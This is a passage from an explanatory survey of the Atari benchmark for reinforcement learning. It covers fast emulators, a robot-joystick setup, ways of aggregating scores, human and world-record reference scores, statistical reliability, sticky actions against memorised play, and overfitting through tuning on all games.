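| System | Hardware | Frames per second | Time for 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, 2013 | one emulator | up to 6,000 | 9.3 hours |
| CuLE, 2019 | 1 GPU | 41,000–155,000 | 22–81 minutes |
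| EnvPool, 2022 | laptop, 12 cores | 49,000 | 67 minutes |
| EnvPool, 2022 | 256 cores | 1.07 million | 3 minutes |
| ALE-VectorEnv, 2026 | 256 threads | up to 1.4 million | 2.3 minutes |
| JAXtari, 2026 | 1 GPU | at least 4 million | under a minute |

With JAXtari, a PPO agent that learned from the screen completed 100 million steps, or 400 million frames (77 days of play at normal speed), in 32 minutes on average. Running the games at a million steps a second would take less than two of those minutes, so the network's computation takes up nearly all the time, as it did for DQN.

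JAXtari's games are imitations of the Atari originals. Delfosse and colleagues had language models check the code against the manuals and had people play both versions side by side, but they warn that small differences in timing and collisions may remain. In their tests on 15 games, agents followed similar learning curves in JAXtari and the ALE and reached scores of the same order of magnitude. That is close enough for trying out ideas, but not for comparing JAXtari scores directly with ALE scores. JAXtari also covers about 45 games so far, fewer than the usual 57.

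Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) describe a different project, also called JAXTARI, in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. It runs the original game code and exactly matches the memory and screen output of the emulator used for DQN in all 64 games tested. They built it to test methods for explaining AI systems, but it also reached about 3.1 million steps a second on one consumer GPU. They measured this speed only on Pong, a simple game, so it is a poor guide to the average across the whole set.

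### What cheap frames encourage

Faster runs make it practical to repeat experiments, which lets researchers tell real improvements from lucky results. Five DQN runs on each of 57 games, at 9.5 days a run, would take one GPU more than seven years. At the speed of the JAXtari runs, the same number of frames would take about three days, though with PPO instead of DQN.

But fast emulation also favors algorithms that use enormous numbers of frames. If researchers compare agents by final score and training time, it makes sense to generate as much play as the hardware allows, even if the agent learns from each frame only once or not at all. A person can learn to play most of these games passably in an afternoon, while Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames per game, or 12 years of continuous play. Agent57, the first agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games, needed 78 billion frames, or 41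 years.

Using billions of frames is a reasonable way to get a good policy when a problem has a fast and accurate simulator, but the result may not carry over to problems where experience is slow or expensive to collect. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, showed that much of the experience Agent57 used was unnecessary. Their agent, MEME, passed the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, which is still 75 days of play. Other researchers limit agents to about two hours of play per game.

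The number of training frames can also change which algorithm looks better. Castro cites a 2024 study that found algorithm rankings highly sensitive to experiment length. A method that beats another at 200 million frames may therefore lose to it at 400,000, so neither result shows which is better in general.

### When the game doesn't wait

The ALE pauses the game while the agent chooses an action, so a network that takes a tenth of a second to choose gets the same score as one that makes the same choices in a thousandth. If the game ran in real time, at 60 frames per second, it would advance six frames while the slower network chose.

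Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a setup in which the game keeps running while the agent chooses its next action. They work at Keen Technologies, the AI company of game programmer John Carmack. A small computer runs the ALE at 60 frames a second and shows the game on a five-inch display. A camera watches the display, a desktop computer runs the agent, and a robot with three motors moves an ordinary Atari joystick. The agent also gets its reward through the camera, from square codes beside the picture that stand for +1, 0 and −1. The system costs less than $1,000.

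Javed and colleagues measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds between a signal appearing on the display and the joystick reaching the right position. This is similar to a person's reaction time and doesn't include the time a network needs to choose the action. The game advances ten frames during the delay. The agent makes 15 decisions a second, so it has usually sent two more commands before the first one takes effect.

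This makes the problem harder, and a stack of recent pictures can't fully make up for it. In Pong, the agent has to steer for where the ball will be, while allowing for moves it has already sent but can't yet see. The network in these experiments received a running summary of the agent's recent actions along with the picture, which probably helps it allow for those moves. The agent also sent each action before doing any learning, so that the learning didn't add to the delay.

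The agent improved on all six games tested (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo) in five and a half hours each. With four or five runs per game, the experiments took about 145 hours. Five and a half hours is about 1.2 million frames, less than a hundredth of the standard budget. The full budget would take one robot 38.6 days per game, and the only way to go faster is to build more robots. Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step, not the score per game, so their results aren't directly comparable with ALE scores.

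Unlike emulators, hardware also wears out. Early versions of the robot loosened their own screws and ground down their plastic gears. The robot's jerky movements wore out the joystick until the team smoothed them. The team also added a reflex that briefly cuts power to a motor when it draws too much current.

In a second experiment, the agents learned for six hours on one robot and then played on another of the same design. They did worse on the second robot in all six games, and the drop was largest in the games where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In a test on two games, the agents improved again when they kept learning on the new robot.

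Javed and colleagues didn't vary the delay itself, so these results don't measure how many points an agent loses because of a 165-millisecond delay. They show that a policy can depend on the exact timing of the machine it learned on, even when the game and the screen are the same. An agent trained for 200 million frames in an emulator that always responds at once would face a bigger change than that. Javed and colleagues propose testing how such agents cope with the robot.

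## Summarising scores across games, and whose human score to use

An agent that plays 57 games gets 57 scores, and most papers reduce them to one or two numbers so that readers can compare agents. Which agent ranks higher can depend on the summary used, the number of training runs, when researchers take the score, and whose play they count as 100%.

### Two agents and five games

The table gives invented scores for two agents as human-normalised percentages, where random play is 0% and DeepMind's human tester is 100%. The lower rows summarise the same scores in five ways.

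| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3,000% | 200% |
| Game 2 | 130% | 120% |
| Game 3 | 110% | 90% |
| Game 4 | 5% | 80% |
| Game 5 | 0% | 70% |
| **Mean** | 649% | 112% |
| **Median** | 110% | 90% |
| **Games above the human level** | 3 | 2 |
| **Mean, capped at 100%** | 61% | 88% |
| **Interquartile mean** | 82% | 97% |

A's mean is much higher, but Game 1 alone accounts for 600 of its 649 points. A's median, or middle score, is also higher. It would be the same if A scored anything from 0% to 110% in Games 4 and 5.

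The capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100%, so A gets no extra credit for its 3,000% and B wins. The interquartile mean averages the scores left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. With five scores, the nearest equivalent is to drop the lowest and highest. That leaves 130, 110 and 5 for A and 120, 90 and 80 for B, so B wins again.

B looks like the better agent if the aim is general ability, because it learned something in every game. But A has a higher mean, a higher median and more games above the human level, and Atari papers commonly report all three measures.

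The mean and median also differ widely for real agents. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) describes an agent that adjusts the styles of play it uses to collect experience during training. After 200 million frames, its mean human-normalised score was 9,621% and its median was 1,146%. In James Bond, the tester had scored only about 274 points more than random play, so the agent's 620,780 points became 226,717%. Averaged over 57 games, that score contributes 3,977 percentage points to the mean, or 41% of it. The agent scored below the tester in seven games, including Pitfall!, where it reached about 3%.

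Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, compared a dozen leading agents and found a different winner for each statistic. GDI had the highest mean, Agent57 had the best capped score, and MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it, had the highest median. Fan, who also led the work on GDI, recommends reporting both the mean and the median, since neither alone is enough.

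Bellemare and colleagues had run into the problem in 2013 with their five learning agents. The agent using LSH features looked far better than the other four when scores were averaged, entirely because of its inflated score in Zaxxon. It no longer did when they used the median. They also proposed showing the distribution of scores, which avoids choosing a single number to summarise them.

### The score distribution and the optimality gap

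A *score distribution* is a curve that shows, for every possible score, what share of the results lie above it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, define it for *M* games with *N* training runs each:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[x_{m,n} > \tau\right]$$

Here *x* is the normalised score of run *n* on game *m*, τ is the score threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if *x* is greater than τ and 0 otherwise.

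For the two invented agents, 60% of A's results and all of B's are above 50%. Above 100%, the shares are 60% for A and 40% for B, and 20% of A's results but none of B's are above 1,000%. The curves cross, so neither agent is better at every level. If one curve were above the other everywhere, the choice of statistic would hardly matter, but Agarwal and colleagues rarely saw this on benchmarks with many games.

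The curve passes through 50% at the median score, and the area under it is the mean, as long as no score is negative. The *optimality gap* is the area between the curve and the top of the chart, up to a score of 100%. It measures how far an agent falls short of the human level on average, with no credit for exceeding it. In the example, the gap is 39 points for A and 12 for B, which is 100 minus the capped mean.

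Bellemare and colleagues drew their curves from each game's average score. Agarwal and colleagues use every run separately, which removes a bias and makes the curve less sensitive to outliers. With five runs on each of 57 games, one lucky run can shift the curve by at most 1/285 at any point. They also replace the count of games above the human level with the share of runs above it.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer to summarise scores with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs across all games. One enormous score can't dominate it, and it uses half the data, whereas the median depends on one or two games. But it drops the bottom quarter of the results, about 14 games' worth of runs in a 57-game benchmark, so it barely penalises an agent that never scores in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!. They suggest also reporting the mean of the lowest quarter if progress on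 the hardest games matters. In their comparison, newer algorithms had higher medians and interquartile means but seemed to do worse in games where they were below the human level.

### How much of a score is luck

Training the same algorithm twice gives two different agents, because the network starts from different random weights, the agent explores differently, and the graphics processor adds some randomness. Each complete training is called a *run*, and a paper's score for a game is the average over its runs.

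Since DQN, papers have usually used five runs or fewer per game. More would be better, but few groups have enough compute for them at the standard 200 million frames. Atari 100k, a test on 26 games with about two hours of play each, requires much less compute for training, but most papers using it still had only three or five runs.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much the median score could vary by luck alone when a paper has only a few runs. They trained five Atari 100k algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. With some extra runs for checking, this came to 18,200 runs and at least 2,400 days of computing. They then drew a few of the 100 runs at random, calculated the median over the 26 games, and repeated this 100,000 times.

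The median varied a lot, and some published medians were far from the value that the full set of runs gave. On Atari 100k, the median needed closer to 50 or 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers tended to think would be plenty.

The median is also biased when there are few runs, and the size and direction of the bias depend on the algorithm. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 3 percentage points, more than a third of SPR's advantage over DrQ. The difference between three runs and 100 was typically about a tenth as large for the interquartile mean as for the median.

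In another test they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage, so they knew the true improvement. Using the median, they needed 25 runs to detect an improvement of 25%, and 100 runs to detect one of 10%. Even with no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%.

Several published comparisons look doubtful in this light:

- OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be the better of the two.
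- CURL's paper reported the best of ten tests made during training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave DER the same treatment, it scored far above CURL's published result.
- SUNRISE, another algorithm for Atari 100k, took the best of eight settings separately for each game. Much of its advantage over DER came from this.
- At 200 million frames, an algorithm called Munchausen-IQN had claimed a better median than Rainbow, and C51, which predicts a whole range of possible future rewards, had a reputation as a large improvement on DQN. In both cases the ranges of plausible scores overlapped heavily. The DQN in the second comparison used Adam, a newer method of adjusting the weights.

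Unlike the others, the problems with CURL and SUNRISE would not have gone away with more runs, because taking a maximum pushes the score up every time. The overlaps are weaker evidence, since they don't show that the newer algorithm is no better. For example, SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but was with more.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that papers report a range instead of a single number, and compute it with a *stratified bootstrap*. Suppose an algorithm has five runs on each of 57 games. For each game, the program draws five scores at random from that game's five, with replacement, so some scores may appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the interquartile mean of the resulting 285 scores. It does this 50,000 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of these means is the confidence interval.

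This method works well with few runs per game because it pools all the games. About ten runs per game were enough to give intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. An interval for a single game often needed 20 to 30 runs or more. The method treats the list of games as fixed, so the intervals in most papers apply only to the games tested. When Agarwal and colleagues redrew the games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider.

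This advice has lasted, with some refinements. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses the bootstrap by default, but notes that it generally needs more data to give a tight range, and that the older Student's t method can do better if the scores fit its assumptions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single run an "anecdote" and warns about making many comparisons at once. If two equally good algorithms are compared on 57 games, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three games will show a false difference. Castro, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since argued for relying less on any aggregate and looking at the games one by one. That seems right for understanding an algorithm, though a few runs give weaker evidence about a single game than about the aggregate.

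### When to take the score

An agent's score goes up and down during training, so researchers also have to choose when to measure it. Machado and colleagues describe three common choices.

One way to score an agent is to test it separately after training, as in the first ALE experiments. Such a test doesn't measure performance during training, so an agent could spend all of training exploring, score terribly, and try to score well only once the test began.

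Many papers instead copied DeepMind's practice of reporting the best version found during training. The highest score from many tests overstates the agent's performance, even if the agent never improves. Suppose an agent's true average is 1,000 points throughout training, and its test results typically miss this by about 100 in either direction. The highest of 50 tests will be about 1,225 on average. Some researchers have removed this bias by running a second, independent test of the chosen version.

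A second test doesn't show whether the agent kept its skill. Machado and colleagues illustrate the problem with learning curves from Centipede, a shooting game. Blob-PROST, the set of hand-designed features that roughly matched DQN, reached a high score early in training, then became unstable and lost most of what it had gained. DQN peaked at a much lower score and was steadier, though its score also dropped at times. The collapse doesn't show up in the score of the best version. The area under the learning curve, another proposed measure, also obscures it, because a long spell of good play outweighs the fall at the end.

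Machado and colleagues propose reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, with no separate test. An agent whose performance has collapsed by then gets a low score, even if it did well earlier. They also propose reporting this average at 10, 50 and 100 million frames, as well as at the full 200 million. In Asterix, Blob-PROST averaged 2,088 points at 10 million frames, 3,411 at 50 million, 3,768 at 100 million and 4,395 at 200 million. Another group can then compare its agent at 10 million frames, using 95% less computation than a full run.

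Their main argument is that agents should keep improving as they gain experience, so an agent should have to play well while it learns. This can penalise exploration, since an agent that is still trying random actions will make mistakes that it could avoid in a test. In the ALE the penalty is smaller than it sounds, because agents that act at random a little of the time tend to score better than agents that never do.

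The rule fits some systems poorly. Ape-X had 360 players that explored at very different rates, so an average over all their episodes wouldn't describe a policy anyone would want to use. A separate test makes more sense for such a system, provided that the researchers decide in advance which version of the network to test.

### The beginner and the tester

The beginner's scores in the 2013 ALE paper are averages of five episodes. Bellemare and colleagues said they meant the scores to give a rough idea of how well their agents played, not to be accurate human benchmarks.

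DeepMind's human score for each game is the average of around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, played by a tester who had practised the game for about two hours. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at the normal 60 frames a second with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload.

These conditions are reasonable, but people have given the resulting scores more authority than one person's two hours of practice can support. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) and Fan's later review list human scores that differ from those in DeepMind's 2015 paper in some games. Both give 861 points for Enduro and 42,055 for Seaquest, where the 2015 paper gave 310 and 20,182. DQN's 302 points in Enduro are 97% of the older human score and 35% of the newer one.

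The choice of random score can matter as much as the choice of human score. In Video Pinball, Toromanoff and colleagues list 15,721 points for random play, and Fan lists 0. Both give the human tester 17,668 points, so the tester's lead over random play is 1,947 points in the first table and 17,668 in the second. Rainbow's 533,937 points convert to about 26,600% with the first table and 3,022% with the second. Using Toromanoff and colleagues' random score for this one game would raise Rainbow's mean over 57 games from the 874% in Fan's review to nearly 1,290%.

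Scores also depend on the time limit. DeepMind gave DQN and the human tester five minutes per episode, while most later papers allowed agents 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and an agent with 30 minutes gets about six times the score for the same play. Toromanoff and colleagues note that in some of these games the leading agents all reach the limit with nearly identical scores, and the small differences are not evidence that one algorithm is better than another.

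### World records as the reference

Toromanoff and colleagues thought the tester's scores were a poor basis for claims that agents were superhuman. They replaced them with world records from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game records, and found a record for 58 of their 61 games. On their scale, random play is still 0% and the world record is 100%.

The next table compares the human reference scores in the five games for which the 2013 paper gives a beginner's score. The tester's scores are the later figures.

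| Game | Beginner, 2013 | Tester | World record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 620 | 8,503 | 1,000,000 |
| Boxing | −2 | 12 | 100 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,087 | 30,826 | 1,000,000 |
| Seaquest | 156 | 42,055 | 999,999 |
| Zaxxon | 820 | 9,173 | 83,700 |

In the median game, the record holder beat random play by about 44 times as many points as the tester did, or about 4,400% on the tester's scale.

Record holders often played for many hours, so Toromanoff and colleagues also removed the 30-minute limit. An episode could run for up to 100 hours, but ended after five minutes without any reward. The longer episodes exposed faults. Battle Zone sometimes froze permanently, and no action could end the game. In Asterix, the score counter reset to zero at a million, and the ALE reported this as a loss of a million points. An agent that played almost perfectly could therefore end with a lower score than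 a weaker one.

They trained Rainbow and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, for 200 million frames on each game.

| Agent | Time limit | Median, world-record scale | Mean, world-record scale | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | none | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | none | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

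Rainbow's published median score was about 200% on the scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%. With the human record as 100% instead, its median was less than 3%. Some agents played without end in games such as Atlantis, and Toromanoff and colleagues counted those games as 200% on the record scale.

The advantage of Rainbow-IQN over Rainbow is harder to judge. Most games had a single run per agent, and the medians differ by only 0.3 points. On the 14 games with five runs each, the median varied by about 0.2 points from run to run. The difference on Asteroids is more convincing because all five Rainbow-IQN runs learned to play indefinitely and none of the five Rainbow runs did.

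Rainbow's originally published scores give a median of 4.20% on the record scale. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with the settings Machado and colleagues recommend, including sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for lost lives, the median fell to 2.61%. That drop of 1.6 percentage points is almost as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow under equal conditions, which was 1.8 points.

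They also looked at why the agents were so far behind the record holders. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300 points, which clipping turns into 1. The agent got more clipped reward by knocking the pins down one at a time, so it learned to avoid strikes. In River Raid, the player can shoot a fuel container for points or collect it to keep flying. The agents shot the fuel and soon died.

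Later agents did much better. Fan completed the list of records for 57 games, and gives a mean of 126% for Agent57 and 154% for GDI. As with the earlier means, a few games far above the record can pull these averages over 100%. GDI beat or equalled 22 records, and at least 35 were not equalled by any agent in the review. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) raised the count from 22 to 24, with a billion frames per game.

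These figures are not strictly comparable with those of Toromanoff and colleagues. Fan kept the 30-minute limit, arguing that in games like Kangaroo an agent can go round in circles forever. The scores also came from separate papers, which averaged them over anywhere from 5 to 1,000 test episodes. Fan also counts a tie as a broken record, as in Breakout, where the human record and GDI's score are both 864.

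### What the tester's score is good for

The usual reply to Toromanoff and colleagues is that the tester's score represents reasonable play by someone who has had a couple of hours to get used to a game, and was never meant to mark the best possible play. Reaching that level is a meaningful goal for an agent that starts out acting at random, and it is the same kind of goal in most games.

Records also have problems as a reference. A record is the best single game anyone has registered, perhaps after years of practice, while an agent's score is an average over many episodes. Comparing the two repeats the mistake of comparing one algorithm's best test with another's average. Agarwal and colleagues left the record scale out of their main analysis because the agents had played for 30 minutes and the record holders for many hours. The record scale also gives less capable agents scores that are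 close together, which makes progress hard to see. Toromanoff and colleagues put most of Rainbow's games in the classes they call failing (below 1%) and poor (below 10%).

The reply defends using the tester's score as a standard for competent play. It does not justify calling an agent superhuman for beating that score, especially when the agent has played for 38 days and the tester practised for two hours. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that scored 5,000 points would beat the tester's 4,753 but reach only 0.4% of the world record of 1,219,200.

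## Overfitting: memorised games and tuning on the whole suite

An agent can get a high score by memorising one good playthrough, so a score above the human tester's, or even above a world record, doesn't show that the agent could repeat it if the game went slightly differently. Researchers can also overfit an algorithm to the whole suite by tuning it on the same games they use to judge it.

### A player that only remembers

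The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of random numbers, and the ALE starts each episode from the same position. In almost all games, the same sequence of joystick actions therefore leads to the same screens and score every time. Someone who found a good sequence could replay it without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit this. It stores every episode it has played in a tree. Each point in the tree is a *history*, the complete sequence of actions and screens since the start of an episode, and each branch is an action taken next. The Brute uses the screens only to tell one history from another, not to recognise objects such as aliens or a paddle. In a deterministic game, the actions alone would be enough for that.

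For each history *h* and action *a*, the Brute records the most points it knows it can still collect:

$$\hat{q}(h, a) = r + \max_{b}\, \hat{q}(h', b)$$

Here *r* is the reward for the action, *h′* is the history that results, and the maximum runs over the actions *b* that could come next. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the Brute never ranks one above an action it has tried. After each episode it updates the values from the last step back to the first. One try is enough to learn an action's result, because the game will respond the same way next time.

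Suppose the Brute's best game of Space Invaders so far earned 150 points and ended at decision 600, when an alien shot its last cannon. In the next episode it replays the same 600 actions, but with a small chance of acting at random at each step. If a random move at decision 590 dodges the fatal shot, the Brute is in a history it has never seen, and it plays at random from there. If it earns another 30 points before it dies, its values now favour the new branch, and it replays the 180-point game from then on. If the new branch goes badly, it returns to the old game. The chance of a random action falls at points the Brute has passed many times, so the opening moves settle first.

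According to Machado and colleagues, a 2015 abstract by the ALE's designers reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues used a different protocol and got a more mixed result. After 50 million frames, the Brute beat both DQN and Blob-PROST (the hand-designed features that roughly matched DQN) in Asterix and Space Invaders, but lost to both in Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest. In Freeway it averaged 1.1 crossings, while the other two averaged 32. Random play almost never gets the chicken across the road, so the Brute had hardly any good sequences to build on.

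Even two wins out of five are a problem for a benchmark of general learning. The Brute learned nothing that would help it if the first alien fired a moment earlier, and you can't tell this from its average score.

### Sticky actions

Sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues added to the ALE, make a memorised list useless by making the joystick slightly unreliable. At every frame, the emulator carries out the agent's chosen action *a* with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise it repeats whatever it carried out in the frame before:

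$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

The length of the delay follows from this rule. Suppose the agent has been moving left, switches to right and keeps asking for right. With probability 1 − *p* the cannon moves right at once. For the change to come exactly one frame late, the emulator must repeat "left" once and then obey, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). For it to come *k* frames late, the emulator must repeat "left" *k* times in a row and then obey:

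$$P(\text{delay} = k) = p^{k}(1-p)$$

With *p* at the recommended 25%, the new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19%, two frames late in 5% and later than that in under 2%. Machado and colleagues print the formula with *p* and 1 − *p* swapped, as (1 − *p*)ᵏ*p*, which would delay three quarters of all changes and contradict their own definition.

The average delay is *p*/(1 − *p*), or a third of a frame, which is less than 6 milliseconds. This is much shorter than the ten-frame delay in the robot set-up with a real joystick. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay, but a memorised list of actions can't. A sequence with ten changes of action that must each land on the right frame plays out as recorded about 6% of the time. With 100 such changes, the chance is about one in three trillion.

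Machado and colleagues repeated their experiment with 25% stickiness. The table shows the average scores before and after the change, next to the scores for random play from the original ALE paper.

| Game | Random play | Brute | Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 435 | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
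| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute's scores dropped to about the level of random play in all five games. DQN's score fell by 11% in Asterix and changed by 3% or less in the other four.

Sticky actions were designed partly to avoid making games harder for agents that don't rely on determinism, and they come close to meeting that goal. Blob-PROST scored lower in all five games, and its 19% loss in Space Invaders is too large to blame on chance with 24 runs. Over 60 games, Machado and colleagues found that the two learning agents scored lower than in earlier published results only in Gopher and in Breakout and Pong, where a paddle has to reach the ball in time.

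Each agent in this experiment trained and played under the same setting, so the results show that DQN can learn without exact repetition, but not that a DQN trained in the deterministic game would cope with sticky actions. A 2015 study by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues discuss, comes closer to testing this. It evaluated evolved agents on 61 games. The version that had memorised its games did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games, but held up better when conditions changed.

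### Random starts and other kinds of noise

Before sticky actions, researchers mostly varied the start of the game. DeepMind began each test episode of DQN with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30. This defeats a single fixed list of actions, but it allows at most 31 different openings, and everything after the opening is still deterministic. A program like the Brute could keep a separate list for each opening. In Freeway the waiting has no effect.

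Other DeepMind researchers started test games from positions that a person had reached. These positions differ much more from one another, and they test how an agent copes with situations it might never have reached by itself. But someone has to choose them, and the game is still deterministic after the start. Machado and colleagues expect methods like the Brute to do well under either kind of start. An agent could also still exploit a bug that needs perfectly timed moves, like the one in Q\*bert.

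Adding noise throughout the episode closes this loophole, but some kinds of noise harm good play more than others. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong hop takes the player off the pyramid and loses a life. If the emulator sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, even a perfect player near an edge would occasionally jump off. If it delayed actions by a random time, the player might keep moving after landing at the edge, even if the agent had already chosen to stop. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the switch will very probably take effect in time.

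OpenAI's Gym instead varied how many frames each action lasts. This doesn't override the agent's choice of action, but every action still takes effect at once, so the agent always has perfect reaction time. It also can't respond to anything that happens while an action lasts, and its rewards are discounted by a varying amount of game time. Letting the game run while the agent computes its next action is the most realistic form of noise, but the results then depend on the computer's speed. If the connection is fast enough, the game becomes deterministic again.

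Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action as the standard, and the current v5 environments use this by default. But Castro wrote in 2025 that most implementations still default to the older method of starting each game with up to 30 "do nothing" actions, and that sticky actions are particularly good at ruling out memorised play when combined with it. The popular NoFrameskip-v4 environments have no sticky actions unless researchers add them.

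*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses the full recommended protocol of sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no information about lives. Machado also co-wrote the paper that recommended the protocol, so this is little evidence of how widely others have adopted it.

### Changing the game itself

Sticky actions disturb a game's timing but don't change its rules or appearance. An agent could react properly to the screen and still depend on details that a person would ignore, such as the exact speed of the cars in Freeway.

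One way to test this is to change a game's settings. Many games had several modes and difficulty levels, which players chose with switches on the console. Changing the mode could alter how objects moved or add new actions. Since 2017 the ALE has let researchers set these switches for single-player games. Machado and colleagues call each combination of mode and difficulty a *flavour*. They saw flavours mainly as a test of transfer, meaning whether learning one game speeds up learning another. Two flavours of Freeway have much more in common than Freeway and Seaquest, so what an agent learned in one is less likely to interfere with learning the other.

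Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default flavour of four games and then tested the same network on other flavours of the same games. It usually did far worse than on the default. In Freeway, an agent with a near-perfect score in the default mode hardly ever crossed the road in a mode with more and faster vehicles. Standard techniques against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

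A drop like this is hard to interpret because faster traffic makes the game harder for anyone. Making the game easier is a more telling test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) did this with HackAtari, a collection of modified ALE games. Agents from several families of algorithms lost many points on simplified versions of games they had mastered, while people did not.

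Pong is the clearest case. Trained agents began to miss in a modified version where the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball, though this should make no difference to a player who watches the ball. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that its position is nearly as informative as the ball's, and the agents had apparently learned to rely on the paddle. Training with sticky actions wouldn't discourage this shortcut, because they don't change how the opponent tracks the ball.

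These tests measure what an agent can do in a changed game without further training. An agent that fails at first might recover after a little practice, and the ordinary ALE score does not measure this kind of flexibility. But the results are evidence against a common interpretation of that score, that an agent with 20 points in Pong has understood that it must hit the ball.

### Five games for tuning and fifty for testing

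Sticky actions guard against agents that memorise. The ALE's original protection against overfitting by researchers was to limit which games they could look at while adjusting a method. Machine-learning researchers normally adjust a method on one set of data and measure it on another, and Bellemare and colleagues did the same with whole games.

Bellemare et al. (2013) used five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) to choose the learning rate, the discount factor, the rate of random actions, and details of the features such as how coarsely to divide the screen. They then kept these settings fixed for the 50 test games.

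To choose the 50 games, they started from the 381 Atari games that Wikipedia listed on 12 July 2012. They kept those that had their own Wikipedia page, offered a single-player mode, ran in the ALE, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. That left 123 games, and they picked 50 of them at random so that they couldn't choose games that suited their agents. Requiring a Wikipedia page probably biased the set towards well-known games, though this bias is unrelated to any particular algorithm.

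The split paid off at once with DISCO, the feature set that looks for moving objects and sorts them into classes. On the five tuning games it scored between 61% and 96% of the best learning agent's result, and always beat random play. On the new games it sometimes failed completely. It scored exactly zero in these five, although the other four learning agents all scored something:

| Game | Random play | DISCO | Range of the other four learning agents |
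|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 2,920 | 0 | 12,751–15,820 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 96–129 |
| River Raid | 1,609 | 0 | 1,310–1,904 |
| Time Pilot | 3,459 | 0 | 1,728–3,741 |
| Tutankham | 23 | 0 | 41–114 |

DISCO subtracts the background, groups what remains into blobs, and merges blobs of similar shape into at most ten classes. Even in Seaquest, a game it was tuned on, it put the oxygen bar and the icon for a spare life in the same class as the fish. The zeros probably come from the grouping and merging, because two of the other feature sets subtract the background in the same way and didn't collapse. On the five tuning games alone, DISCO looked somewhat weaker than its rivals, but its results gave no reason to expect it to break down.

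### How the split lapsed

By 2017 researchers were applying the split between tuning and test games inconsistently. Machado and colleagues found that some papers had chosen their settings using the entire suite, and some had chosen different settings for every game. Others kept the split but tuned on more games. Blob-PROST, for example, was tuned on the original five plus Breakout, Enduro, Pong and Q\*bert. In 2025 Castro wrote that the split had become less common and that most results now came from a single set of games used for both tuning and testing.

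The literature gives no measured reason for this, but the incentives are clear. A group that wants to compare its agent with published results needs an average over the same games, which usually include the tuning games. The test games also didn't stay unseen for long, and a fixed suite gives no way to undo that. Once hundreds of papers had reported scores on them, a researcher could tune on only five games and still start from a network design and learning rate that others had kept because they worked on all 57.

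When researchers choose settings using the whole suite, it is hard to tell whether an algorithm is better or just better tuned. Castro cites a 2024 study that found that deep reinforcement learning agents are quite sensitive to their settings, and that the degree of sensitivity and the resulting ranking vary widely from game to game.

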